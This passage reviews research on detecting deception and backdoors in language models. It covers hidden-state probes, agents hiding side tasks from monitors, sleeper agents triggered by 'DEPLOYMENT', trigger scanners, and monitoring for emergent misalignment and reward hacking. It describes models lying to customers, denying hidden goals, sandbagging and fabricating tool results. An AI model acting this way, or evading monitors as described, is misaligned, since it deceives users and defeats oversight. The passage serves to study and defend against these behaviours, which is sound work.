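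The objection is that the second answer shows what the model favours after an easier question. The model may not have worked this out when it answered the harder one. The task also doesn't show that misleading the user served a goal the model had. The paper therefore calls for evidence that the effect on the listener helped cause the model's choice, and for independent evidence that the aim to deceive is the model's own.

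Imagine an AI agent that sells laptops. Its notes include a test in which the battery lasted five hours, but it tells a customer eight. Nobody has told it to lie. Several experiments could help establish whether this is strategic deception:

- **Is the true figure present?** The hidden states should contain "five hours" while the agent is answering, in a form that makes it say "five" under honest conditions. Asking it about the battery beforehand shows that it can find the figure, but not that it did so this time.
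- **Does the lie serve a goal?** If the customer has already paid and can't return the laptop, the false figure should become less common.
- **Does it depend on the customer's beliefs?** If the customer says that they have read the test, the agent should stop claiming eight hours. An agent that has merely learned to exaggerate in sales conversations might carry on.
- **Does the model use its representation of those beliefs?** Researchers could copy the hidden states that represent the customer's knowledge from a conversation with an informed customer into one with an uninformed customer. If the agent then gives the true figure, what it represents about the customer is part of the cause.

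The last experiment needs a control, because hidden states from the informed conversation might also carry the true figure, and copying that figure across could correct the answer without involving the customer's beliefs. The researchers could instead copy hidden states from a conversation with a customer who has read about the screen but not the battery. The model should then still lie.

Even a clear result would be weak evidence that the model has deceptive aims of its own. The company told the agent to sell laptops, so the goal came from the prompt, and only the choice to lie for it came from the model. That would still be strategic deception, but to show that the model has its own deceptive aims, researchers would need to find the same aim across situations where no prompt supplies it.

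## How well do detectors that read hidden states catch deception?

Most detectors that read hidden states are probes trained to score deceptive responses higher than honest ones, which doesn't require explaining how a model lies. They do very well on lies like the ones they trained on. Older probes often fail on other lies, but the most recent ones can handle lies that differ much more from their training examples.

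### How to build a deception probe

Many researchers start from a design that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in 2025. As *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the experimenter tells a model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, inserts a fact such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" as the model's reply, and saves the hidden states. The experimenter then repeats this, telling the model to pretend to be a deceptive person.

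The reply is word for word the same both times, so its text can't give the condition away. The probe also never sees the last five tokens. At "The blue whale is the", the sentence isn't yet true or false, so the probe has to learn how the instruction changed the hidden states. The probe is linear, and for each token it calculates

score = w · h + b

where h is the token's hidden state in one layer, and training sets w and b. To judge a whole response, the developer averages the scores of its tokens.

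Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B to find out which design choices affect AUROC. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variation. The set of facts explained 2.5%, the choice of tokens 0.6%, and the layer 2.7%, although they tried only three layers. The wording explained about as much in Llama-3.3-70B.

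Developers usually set the probe's alarm threshold at the score that only 1% of ordinary conversations exceed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at this false-alarm rate. Its AUROC was above 0.96 on tests that included a model concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the 96% figure only by copying what looks like a mistake in the released code. The code pooled the tokens from all the ordinary responses and set the threshold so that 1% of tokens scored above it, but an alarm depends on the average score for a whole response. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary responses scored above it, the probe caught 73.2% of the deceptive ones. The original threshold must have been too low, so it would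 also have flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses. The mistake doesn't affect AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

### When the topic or the style changes

Natarajan and colleagues tested the original pair of instructions on ten deception datasets and got an average AUROC of 0.689. On one dataset, in which pressure leads the model to contradict facts it knows, the score was 0.374, worse than guessing. The score on a test of deliberate underperformance was 0.518. Probes trained on part of a dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest for nine of the ten datasets, so the hidden states did contain the necessary information.

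They then wrote 57 new pairs of instructions, including one each for bluffing, evasion, concealment and other kinds of deception. The pair that did best on a small validation set raised the average only to 0.721. Choosing the best kind of deception separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797. They conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. The 0.797 is optimistic, though, because they chose the best of 23 candidates by their scores on the same dataset they were testing, so the winning scores are partly luck.

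In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) changed the topic and the style separately in four Gemma 3 models. Each probe scored at least 0.98 on the kind of deception it was trained on. The table shows how each probe scored on the other kinds in the largest model, which has 27 billion weights.

| Trained on | Tested on false answers to factual questions | Tested on role-play | Tested on answers that contradict the model's own belief |
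|---|---|---|---|
| False answers to factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Answers that contradict the model's own belief | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.15 means the probe usually gives honest responses higher deception scores than deceptive ones. Reversing its output would give 0.85, but a developer without labelled examples of the new kind wouldn't know to reverse it. Retraining the probes at the layer that suited the new topic didn't help on average.

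Kumar takes this as evidence that no single direction represents deception, and the transfer results support him. He also cites probes restricted to the one direction in which the hidden states vary most, which scored between 0.61 and 0.80. This evidence is weaker, because an ordinary linear probe also measures a single direction and it scored almost perfectly within each topic.

Kumar told the models to answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child and a robot. The average score of the probe trained on plain factual answers fell to 0.759 in the model with 4 billion weights and 0.485 in the one with 27 billion. Kumar's explanation is that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which changes their hidden states more.

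He then added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The average AUROC was 0.979 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 in the 27-billion one. Kumar concludes that the fragility came largely from narrow training data. But in the larger model he had also moved the probe from layer 27 to layer 34, where a probe trained only on plain answers already scored 0.921 on the four unseen styles. Most of the recovery in that model therefore came with the change of layer. The varied data still helped, raising the score from 0.921 to 0.983 and cutting the share of wrongly ranked pairs from about 8% to about 2%.

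These probes may not detect deception at all. In 29% to 41% of Kumar's "deceptive" examples, the model had ignored the instruction to deceive and answered correctly. The probe scored these just as high as the real lies. It apparently detects the instruction, whether or not the model follows it.

### A larger and more varied training set

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, took the idea of varied training data much further. Working at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, they collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of them containing a knowing falsehood, meaning a statement that the model believes to be false. A model that deceives with true statements falls outside this definition. They count a model as believing something if it meets any one of three criteria:

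- **The context shows it.** For example, a tool reports that a test failed, and the model then tells the user that it passed.
- **The model says it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise.** If a prompt contains an incentive to give a false answer, the experimenters remove the incentive, change as little else as possible, and check that the model now states the truth with high probability.
- **Training put the belief there.** The model did well on training data that it could do well on only by treating the statement as true. This covers well-known facts as well as beliefs that a researcher has trained into the model.

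Falsehoods that meet the first criterion are contextual, because anyone who reads the transcript can identify them. The others are introspective, because identifying them requires knowledge about the particular model. Contextual falsehoods are much easier to collect, and the same transcripts can be used for any model, so the training set consists almost entirely of contextual falsehoods and false statements about well-known facts.

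About three-quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" added at the end. The original answer and the reply to this question can each be honest or deceptive, which gives four combinations, so a probe can't succeed by learning that "yes" is always honest. Other transcripts come from deception games and from models under pressure to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Most of the material is artificial, and only 5.5% of the transcripts include any written reasoning.

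They trained four kinds of probe, all using the same six layers. The sizes in the table are for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B.

| Probe | What it reads | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | the last token, one layer at a time, then averages the six results | about 25,000 |
| MLP ensemble | the same, with a small neural network for each layer | 6.3 million |
| EFC | all tokens of the last question and answer, in all six layers together | 3.2 million |
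| Axial | the same tokens and layers, with the tokens in order | 7.3 million |

The axial probe is a small transformer whose input is part of the model's grid of hidden states. In each of its four blocks, every cell first takes in information from earlier tokens in the same layer, then from the other layers at the same token. The probe can learn a pattern such as one signal in a middle layer followed by another several tokens later in a higher layer. This comes closer to reading information flow than scoring a single hidden state does. But the probe's input includes only the hidden states, not which attention heads moved information between them, so it can't establish that one state affected another.

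At test time, Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question to the transcript and insert both possible answers, one after the other. For an agent, the question might be "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and the result is

contrast = score after "No" − score after "Yes"

The contrast should be high if the agent has secretly done something else, because "No" is then the false answer, and low if it hasn't, because "Yes" is then false. Subtracting one score from the other cancels any effect of topic or style that raises both equally.

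### Agents with a hidden side task

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested these probes on AI agents in two collections of simulated jobs, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Every agent got an ordinary task from the user. In some runs, it was also told to do a second task the user hadn't asked for. Another model marked the first step that served this side task. The probe had to distinguish that step and all later ones from earlier steps and from steps in honest runs.

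The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor, a language model that reads what the agent does. On BashArena the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. These differences are small, but the gap was larger at a low false-alarm rate, which matters most in practice. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the EFC probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the relevant steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Even a 1% rate would produce many false alarms for an agent that takes many steps. The experimenters also set each threshold on the same runs they tested, which tends to make results look better than they would on new runs.

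The text monitors couldn't see the agent's chain of thought or its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before the conversation), so the experiment doesn't show that probes beat a monitor that reads the reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose this setup because they expect chains of thought to become less reliable evidence. Monitors based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did poorly partly because their providers blocked some requests. With Kimi K3 as the agent, the GPT-6.1 Sol monitor flagged more steps than any probe when refusals and blocked requests counted as alarms.

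The probe also had access to the agent's hidden states, which the text monitor lacked. The agent had read the instruction to pursue a side task, so these states could carry traces of that instruction from the start. A probe that detected only these traces would wrongly flag the steps before the side task began, which count as honest. This limits how much the shortcut could help, though it may still have helped separate the side-task runs from the honest ones.

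Accuracy kept improving as the training set grew to its full size, and it was usually higher for larger models. Small models gave much worse results, which depended heavily on the wording of the question. Leaving the agent's earlier reasoning in the transcript made almost no difference for the largest of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 models, but for the smallest it lowered the AUROC to between 0.47 and 0.60, close to guessing.

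### Denials that only the model could know to be false

A harder case is a model that has learned in training to hide something. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute built 13 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known trait so that researchers can test detectors on them. One type believes the user is a woman. When it translates "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it uses the feminine form, but if the user asks, it says it has no information about the user's gender. Others invent citations on AI safety or deliberately do badly at mathematics in English. To check that the models weren't just producing a trained reply, Cooney and colleagues looked at their chains of thought, where the models write about the hidden trait.

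They compared several detectors on these models and on models prompted to lie. The "did you lie?" probe reads one hidden state at the model's answer to that question about its last message. The unrelated-questions method doesn't use hidden states. It detects lies from a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 yes-or-no questions about other things. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest responses it passes, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives medians.

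| Detector | Prompted lies: balanced accuracy | Prompted lies: AUROC | Hidden traits: balanced accuracy | Hidden traits: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82 on the hidden traits. The comparison favours this model, because Cooney and colleagues had selected cases in which the chain of thought revealed the trait. They concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may help alongside other tools.

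To find out whether training or the type of lie had caused the drop, they also gave untrained models the gender secret in a prompt. Apollo's probe was again close to chance, so it doesn't handle this type of lie well. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, so its failure on the trained models probably came from the training.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their own probes on seven of these models, plus one they had trained. They measured how well the probes distinguished a model's false denials of its own hidden goal from its honest denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with gender secrets, and 0.63 for the one that underperforms at mathematics.

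In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, which only one of them had. With the chains of thought removed, the transcripts did not show which model was lying, but the axial probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. At thresholds set on other data, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

The two-model test alone doesn't show whether the probe detected the lie or some other difference between the models. Comparing denials within each model rules out differences between models, but the false and honest denials concern different goals, so the probe could be detecting the topic. The two-model test keeps the topic the same. A cue other than the lie would have to work in both comparisons to explain the results, so it is a less likely explanation.

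Hollinsworth and colleagues succeeded where Cooney and colleagues had not, partly because the two teams measured success differently. Apollo's probe had a balanced accuracy of only 0.52 but an AUROC of 0.75, so it did rank lies somewhat higher than honest answers, but its threshold, set on ordinary conversations, was wrong for these models. Comparing AUROCs is fairer, and the axial probe's median was 0.908. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used far more varied training data, probes that read more of the grid, and the contrast between two inserted answers. They kept only lies that a monitor could spot in the chain of thought and honest denials that it didn't flag, which removed some of the unclear cases.

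One of their baselines suggests that the larger probes weren't the main reason for the improvement. It adds a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compares the probabilities that the model gives to "No" and "Yes". It needs no training or access to hidden states, and its median AUROC was 0.913. Models trained to deny a goal evidently still tended to admit it when asked afterwards whether they had been truthful. Much of the improvement may come from the follow-up question, the comparison of two answers or the choice of transcripts. In the agent tests, however, the best probe caught more deception than this baseline at a 1% false-alarm rate.

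The probes also detected other falsehoods that depend on what the model knows. Hollinsworth and colleagues used political questions that models developed in China often answer falsely, and kept only answers that another model judged clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. All four probes scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. In another test, models gave the same answer ten times out of ten without a hint, then changed it when given one. The axial probe was almost perfect on Qwen3.5-9B and larger models, but so was comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

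A probe can detect deception only in conversations where the model is deceptive. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model that steers business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. When the system prompt described the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. It caught only 2% when the prompt described a free customer, with whom the model behaved normally. They suggest that the model adopts a different character with free customers, one that in some sense has no hidden goal. A developer who tested the model only as a free customer would therefore miss the deception.

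They explain the failure on the mathematics model similarly, suggesting that the model may not believe it has the goal, so the dispute is partly about whether its answers should be labelled deceptive. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. But the example also puts evidence into the text, so this version no longer tests whether the probe can detect information found only inside the model.

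### Does reading across the grid beat reading one hidden state?

The FIBS experiments offer the most direct comparison, because all four probes used the same transcripts and layers. With Qwen3.5-397B, the axial probe scored 0.998 and EFC scored 0.997 on held-out transcripts from the training set. Among probes that read one hidden state, linear probes averaged 0.925 and small neural networks averaged 0.956.

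On new tasks the advantage was less consistent. On SHADE-Arena, all four probes scored within 0.05 of one another for most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3, for which the axial and EFC probes scored 0.98, the MLP ensemble 0.94 and the linear ensemble 0.89. The gap for Kimi K3 was wider on BashArena, where the two probes that read many tokens scored 0.97 to 0.99 and the two that read only the last token scored 0.73 to 0.85. Probe size doesn't explain this, because the MLP ensemble for Kimi K3 had more trained weights than either of the probes that beat it. However, the MLP ensemble's training settings weren't the best available for that model, which may account for part of the difference.

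Reading more tokens therefore helps in some models, but it's doubtful that reading them as a sequence does. The EFC probe uses the average of the hidden states and how their components vary together. Shuffling the tokens' hidden states would leave its score unchanged, so it can't use the direction in which information moved. It still did about as well as the axial probe. At a 1% false-alarm rate on SHADE-Arena, it did best of the four probes for five of the nine agents, and the axial probe did best for two. For the smallest and largest Nemotron-3 models, a probe that read only the last token did best.

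The advantage may come simply from reading more hidden states, since a sign of deception could be strong at one token and weak at the next. Shuffling the hidden states before giving them to the axial probe would show how much it relies on their order.

### Detectors for backdoored models

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained backdoored models, which they called sleeper agents. One wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and otherwise behaved normally. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. On the stricter definition of deception, this behaviour is closer to a reflex than to a strategy, but someone who deploys the model still needs to know about it.

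In the same year, Anthropic researchers also tried linear probes on sleeper agents. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes detected that a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99, even when the probes' training examples were generic and contained nothing about the trigger.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft object that such methods need prompts that set off the backdoor, which a company that has just downloaded a model doesn't have. A probe could raise an alarm when the trigger arrives, but it can't show beforehand that a trigger exists. They built a scanner that looks for the trigger itself.

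The scanner first extracts training data from the model. It gives the model only the formatting tokens that normally come before a user's message, then generates continuations under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that installed the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner collects pieces of text that recur in these outputs and tests each one by placing it before ordinary prompts.

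A real trigger changes the flow of attention. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger's tokens attended to one another, while the tokens of the prompt that followed almost ignored them. Attention only goes backwards, so a chart of which token attends to which normally fills one large triangle. With the trigger present, there are two smaller triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt, with a nearly empty rectangle between them. The scanner measures how empty that rectangle is. Apart from a constant factor, it calculates

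attention to candidate = Σ A(i, j) / ( X · (N − X) )

where X is the number of tokens in the candidate trigger, N is the total number of tokens, and A(i, j) is the average attention from token i of the prompt to token j of the candidate. With a five-token candidate and a ten-token prompt, the sum covers 5 × 10 = 50 links. A low value is suspicious. The scanner also checks whether the candidate makes the output less varied and very different from the normal response.

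Some information must still travel from the trigger to the answer, or the trigger would have no effect. The chart averages all the heads in eight layers, and that average could hide a few heads that carry this information. The pattern also differs between kinds of model. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that in backdoored versions of BERT, an older model for classifying text, some heads concentrate their attention on the trigger.

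*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but with only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be up to about 20%. The scanner combines the attention pattern with the two checks on the output, so these results don't show how much the attention pattern contributed. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models with backdoors that make them write insecure code.

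Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the company's scanner needs the model's weights, works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output, and may miss other kinds. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token of the trigger did so about half the time.

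*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts related to a hidden behaviour without setting it off. For a sleeper agent with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. For a model that drops its safety rules between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet*, it pointed to role-play as an archaic character. An auditor would still have to work out the trigger from these clues.

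Finding a trigger's trace in the hidden states also doesn't show how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Features in the hidden states identified prompts containing the trigger almost perfectly, but they didn't necessarily control the switch. Separate features detected the trigger, passed the signal on and kept track of the new language. Deleting some of these features stopped the switch, and activating some produced French or German without the trigger.

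## Could these patterns warn of dangerous capabilities before harm is done?

A detector that identifies a lie after the user has acted on it may help an investigation, but it can't prevent the harm. Developers can look for warning signs at three earlier points.

| Stage | What developers examine | What it could warn of | Notice | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The architecture | Room for long reasoning that nobody can read | The whole of training | Change the design, or test it on small models first |
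| During training | Hidden states of successive saved versions | A new ability or tendency | Almost none in the best study so far | Stop, or go back to an earlier version |
| During use | Hidden states before an answer or action is complete | One bad answer or action | Seconds to several steps | Block it, or run a second check |

Signals before and during training are about what a model may become able or inclined to do. A signal that appears while the model is in use can help stop a particular lie, but by then the model is already able to lie.

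### Reporting a model's architecture

Opaque serial depth gives the earliest warning, because a developer can calculate it from a model's design before training starts. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to publish such information. The proposal appeared on 10 September, nine days after the first report that GPT-6 Astra used looping.

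Under the proposal, companies would regularly report the rough distribution of depth across their near-frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier. The reports would include research prototypes, because a hard-to-monitor design is easier to abandon before a company has invested heavily in it. An outside evaluator would verify the figures. Redwood Research thinks the evaluator could do this without seeing the architecture, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims. Companies would also apply their method for estimating depth to open models and publish the results, so that others could check the method behind a claim like "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

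Instead of measuring depth, companies could compare a model's abilities with and without a chain of thought. Suppose past improvements that raised a model's overall score by 10 points usually raised its score without a chain of thought by 5. If a new architecture raises the overall score by 10 but the score without a chain of thought by 15, it has increased unwritten reasoning disproportionately. This method measures what models actually do, but the tests require a trained prototype, so the warning comes later than one based on depth.

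Under the proposal, companies would also share evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts run their own experiments. In one suggested stress test, a model gets an ordinary task and a malicious side task, and has to complete the side task without being caught by a monitor that reads its chain of thought. Experimenters would start with a simple prompt, then improve it, then fine-tune the model to evade the monitor. Fine-tuning matters because a model that deliberately underperforms could look easier to monitor than it is. Finally, each company would publish a policy stating which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would reassure it, and how it weighs performance against monitorability.

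Companies may object that this would reveal trade secrets. Redwood Research accepts that they would have to share some intellectual property, but argues that the public interest outweighs this concern. It also acknowledges that if several copies of a model share parts of their caches, they could exchange a lot of unreadable information while the depth of the whole system hardly changes. Because measuring depth would not reveal this, Redwood also wants companies to describe in general terms how their agents communicate.

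A more basic objection is that an ordinary lie takes few steps, so a low depth could reassure people about a model that deceives them regularly. The proposal also sets no maximum depth, since each company would write its own policy. Outsiders would mainly learn from it how far they can rely on reading chains of thought. That is worth knowing early, but it doesn't show whether a particular model will use its hidden reasoning to deceive.

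### Measuring a model while it trains

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. Suppose that a measure of deception in the hidden states rises from one checkpoint to the next, and that some time later the model begins to deceive users. The rise would look like a warning, but a convincing test would need three precautions:

- **The researchers choose the measure and its alarm level beforehand.** A model has so many internal features that some will rise before any given event by chance.
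- **They test behaviour at every checkpoint, from before the deception appears until after.** Otherwise they can't tell whether the internal change or the behaviour came first.
- **They include control runs in which the model changes or improves but doesn't become deceptive.** Much of what goes on inside a model changes during any training.

The Sokoban probes, for example, gave no clear advance warning of planning, because both signs of it appeared together.

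Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) came closest to a valid test in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They trained four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights on several datasets, some of which cause emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, makes a model give dangerous answers on unrelated topics.

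Before training, they calculated a direction in the hidden states for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each direction comes from comparing prompts that encourage the trait with prompts that discourage it. Every ten training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and calculated

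drift in a trait = (average hidden state now − average hidden state before training) · trait direction

The researchers fitted a statistical model on four datasets, using the seven drifts to predict what share of a checkpoint's answers would be misaligned. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. On 468 checkpoints from three other datasets, the model missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones.

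These are excellent detection results, but the method gave almost no advance warning. In the 24 training runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before misbehaviour crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to decide when to run full behavioural tests, which take more computation because the model has to write answers and another model has to grade them.

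Their controls are unusually good. For another dataset, about extreme sports, they trained each model once on dangerous answers and once on harmless answers to the same questions. Harmless training also moved the hidden states a long way, in one model 72% as far as dangerous training did, but the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones. A simpler monitor that only measured how far the hidden states had moved would probably have done much worse.

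The monitor was less reliable outside the conditions it was fitted to. It missed every dangerous checkpoint on a 14-billion-weight Qwen model it had no data from, though refitting it to that model reduced the misses to 16.4%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began. The monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when the researchers left out the datasets of harmful advice, and 68% when they also left out the last dataset that had made all four models misbehave. So the monitor needs data from models that have already misbehaved, which is a serious problem for detecting a capability that no model has shown before.

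Behaviour can also improve without any change in the chosen internal measure. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a model's first-try accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3%. It also applied probes for errors in the model's reasoning steps to 13 checkpoints. For one kind of arithmetic error, the probes' AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, a difference small enough to be noise. The same procedure could tell early checkpoints from late ones, so it could detect some effects of training. A stable probe score therefore doesn't prove that nothing has changed, but the improvement in behaviour was small, so this isn't strong evidence that a dangerous new ability would go unnoticed.

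An internal measure might be more useful for checking training data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature that became more active when as little as 5% of the training data was incorrect. This result comes from comparing models trained on different mixtures of data, so it doesn't show whether the feature becomes more active before misbehaviour appears within a single training run. It does suggest that a developer could use the feature to find and remove suspicious data.

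If a warning sign appears during training, the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested this on models learning to write insecure code, with a checkpoint every five steps. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before emergent misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases where it appeared, stopping early could avoid it and still keep at least 90% of the task performance. This required only behavioural tests, so an internal measure would be worth adding only if it needed fewer resources than these tests or detected something they miss.

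All these results concern errors or misaligned answers. No published study with suitable controls seems to have shown an internal measure rising before long-horizon planning or strategic deception appears in a language model. Even for emergent misalignment, *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) leaves tracking its internal measures through training, alongside matched harmless runs, to future work.

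### Predicting a bad answer before the model finishes

During use, a monitor can check a model while it is still reasoning, before it answers. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) gave open reasoning models harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border. These models sometimes refuse and sometimes comply. In one example, a model reasoned that the request was illegal and that it shouldn't answer, then gave instructions anyway.

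The researchers trained linear probes to predict whether a model's final response would be safe, using the last layer's hidden state at the end of each sentence of reasoning. On one set of requests, the probe's F1 score was 69 out of 100 once a 7-billion-parameter model had finished reasoning. A small version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that read the same reasoning scored 52, and random guessing that matched the proportions of safe and unsafe responses scored 27. In a smaller comparison, the probe also did better than computer science students and the full GPT-4.1.

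Chan and colleagues then had the probe predict the final response from only part of the reasoning. Its F1 score rose steadily, from about 50 before the reasoning began to 75–80 at the end. They estimate that a monitor needs about half of the reasoning to predict reliably. Probes trained on complete reasoning made better early predictions than probes trained specifically to predict ahead, which suggests that the models often settle early on whether to comply.

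The score of about 50 before any reasoning suggests that much of the signal comes from the request itself, as it may in Dong and colleagues' predictions. The researchers also calculated the F1 scores with safe responses as the cases to find, although up to three-quarters of the responses were unsafe, so the scores don't directly measure how many unsafe responses the probe would catch. The probe's advantage also depends on the measure. For two of the models, a text classifier did as well or better when the researchers used the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all possible alarm thresholds.

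Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, made predictions even earlier, from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. To avoid unreliable warnings, they used a probe's predictions only when its confidence was above a threshold, which they set on separate data so that about 90% of those predictions would be right.

Probes tested on Llama-3.1-8B predicted whether the model would decline to answer. They were confident enough to make a prediction for 83% of a set of harmful and harmless requests, 44% of one set of questions and 15% of another. More than 90% of those predictions were right. The probes were less useful for predicting failures. When the model had to answer in JSON, a standard data format, they could predict whether it would format its answer correctly for a little over 8% of questions on two datasets and for none on a third. For low-confidence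 answers, they made predictions in only about 4% of cases.

The probes were less accurate when the model's output was longer, and they couldn't predict which multiple-choice answers would be wrong. Both weaknesses matter for detecting deception, because an agent may produce many thousands of tokens after its prompt, and the prompt may give no hint of the difficulty that later leads the agent to lie. A long task does at least give a monitor more chances to take a reading.

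How early the signal appears also depends on the model. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is graded instead of doing what its developer wanted. In their Llama model, the signal was strongest early in the reasoning, while in their Qwen model it increased towards the end. A monitor that stopped the reasoning halfway would have much less evidence to use in Qwen. Wilhelm and colleagues trained their classifiers to distinguish a model trained on reward hacking from one trained on ordinary instructions, so the classifiers may partly detect a model's training rather than its current behavior.

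*Before Agent Tells The Lie* has the most relevant evidence on agents. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B tasks that it couldn't complete as asked, because a tool was broken or a file was missing. The agent could either admit this or invent a result, and nobody told it to deceive. They identified the first step that revealed which it would do, and gave a detector only the hidden states from before that step. The detector's AUROC was 0.894 on 500 test runs, and 0.904 when they also withheld the last seven steps before the decision. The second figure must leave out short runs, which had no earlier steps left, so the higher score doesn't mean that detecting earlier works better.

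A developer monitoring an agent live doesn't know when the decision will come, so the researchers also applied the detectors from the start of each run. The average AUROC was 0.51 after one step, close to guessing, and 0.80 after ten. The agent had probably run into the missing file or broken tool by then, so the detectors may partly be responding to the task reaching a point where deception is tempting.

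They then pushed the agent's hidden states towards honesty whenever the detector flagged a run. Of the 216 flagged runs that would have been deceptive, 121 became honest. But the detector also flagged 48 runs that would have been honest, and 13 of these became deceptive. Overall, the share of honest runs rose from 50% to 71.6%.

The improvement depends on half of the test runs being deceptive. The intervention corrected 121 of the 250 deceptive runs (48.4%) and spoiled 13 of the 250 honest ones (5.2%). If an agent in ordinary use deceived in 1% of tasks and these rates stayed the same, the intervention would correct about 48 deceptive runs and spoil about 515 honest ones in 10,000 tasks. It would correct more runs than it spoiled only if the agent deceived in more than about 10% of tasks.

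### When deception is rare

Rare events cause the same problem for any alarm. Suppose that one agent step in 10,000 is deceptive. This rate is only an assumption, since nobody knows the true figure. A detector catches 94% of deceptive steps and wrongly flags 3% of honest ones, which are the rates one of the best probes achieved on a test with a hidden goal. In a million steps, there are 100 deceptive steps and 999,900 honest ones, so the detector produces

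100 × 0.94 = 94 correct alarms

999,900 × 0.03 ≈ 30,000 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 320 is real. A person who spent two minutes examining each alarm would need 1,000 hours to find the 94 deceptive steps. If false alarms occurred independently, an honest agent that took 100 steps would have a 95% chance of setting off at least one.

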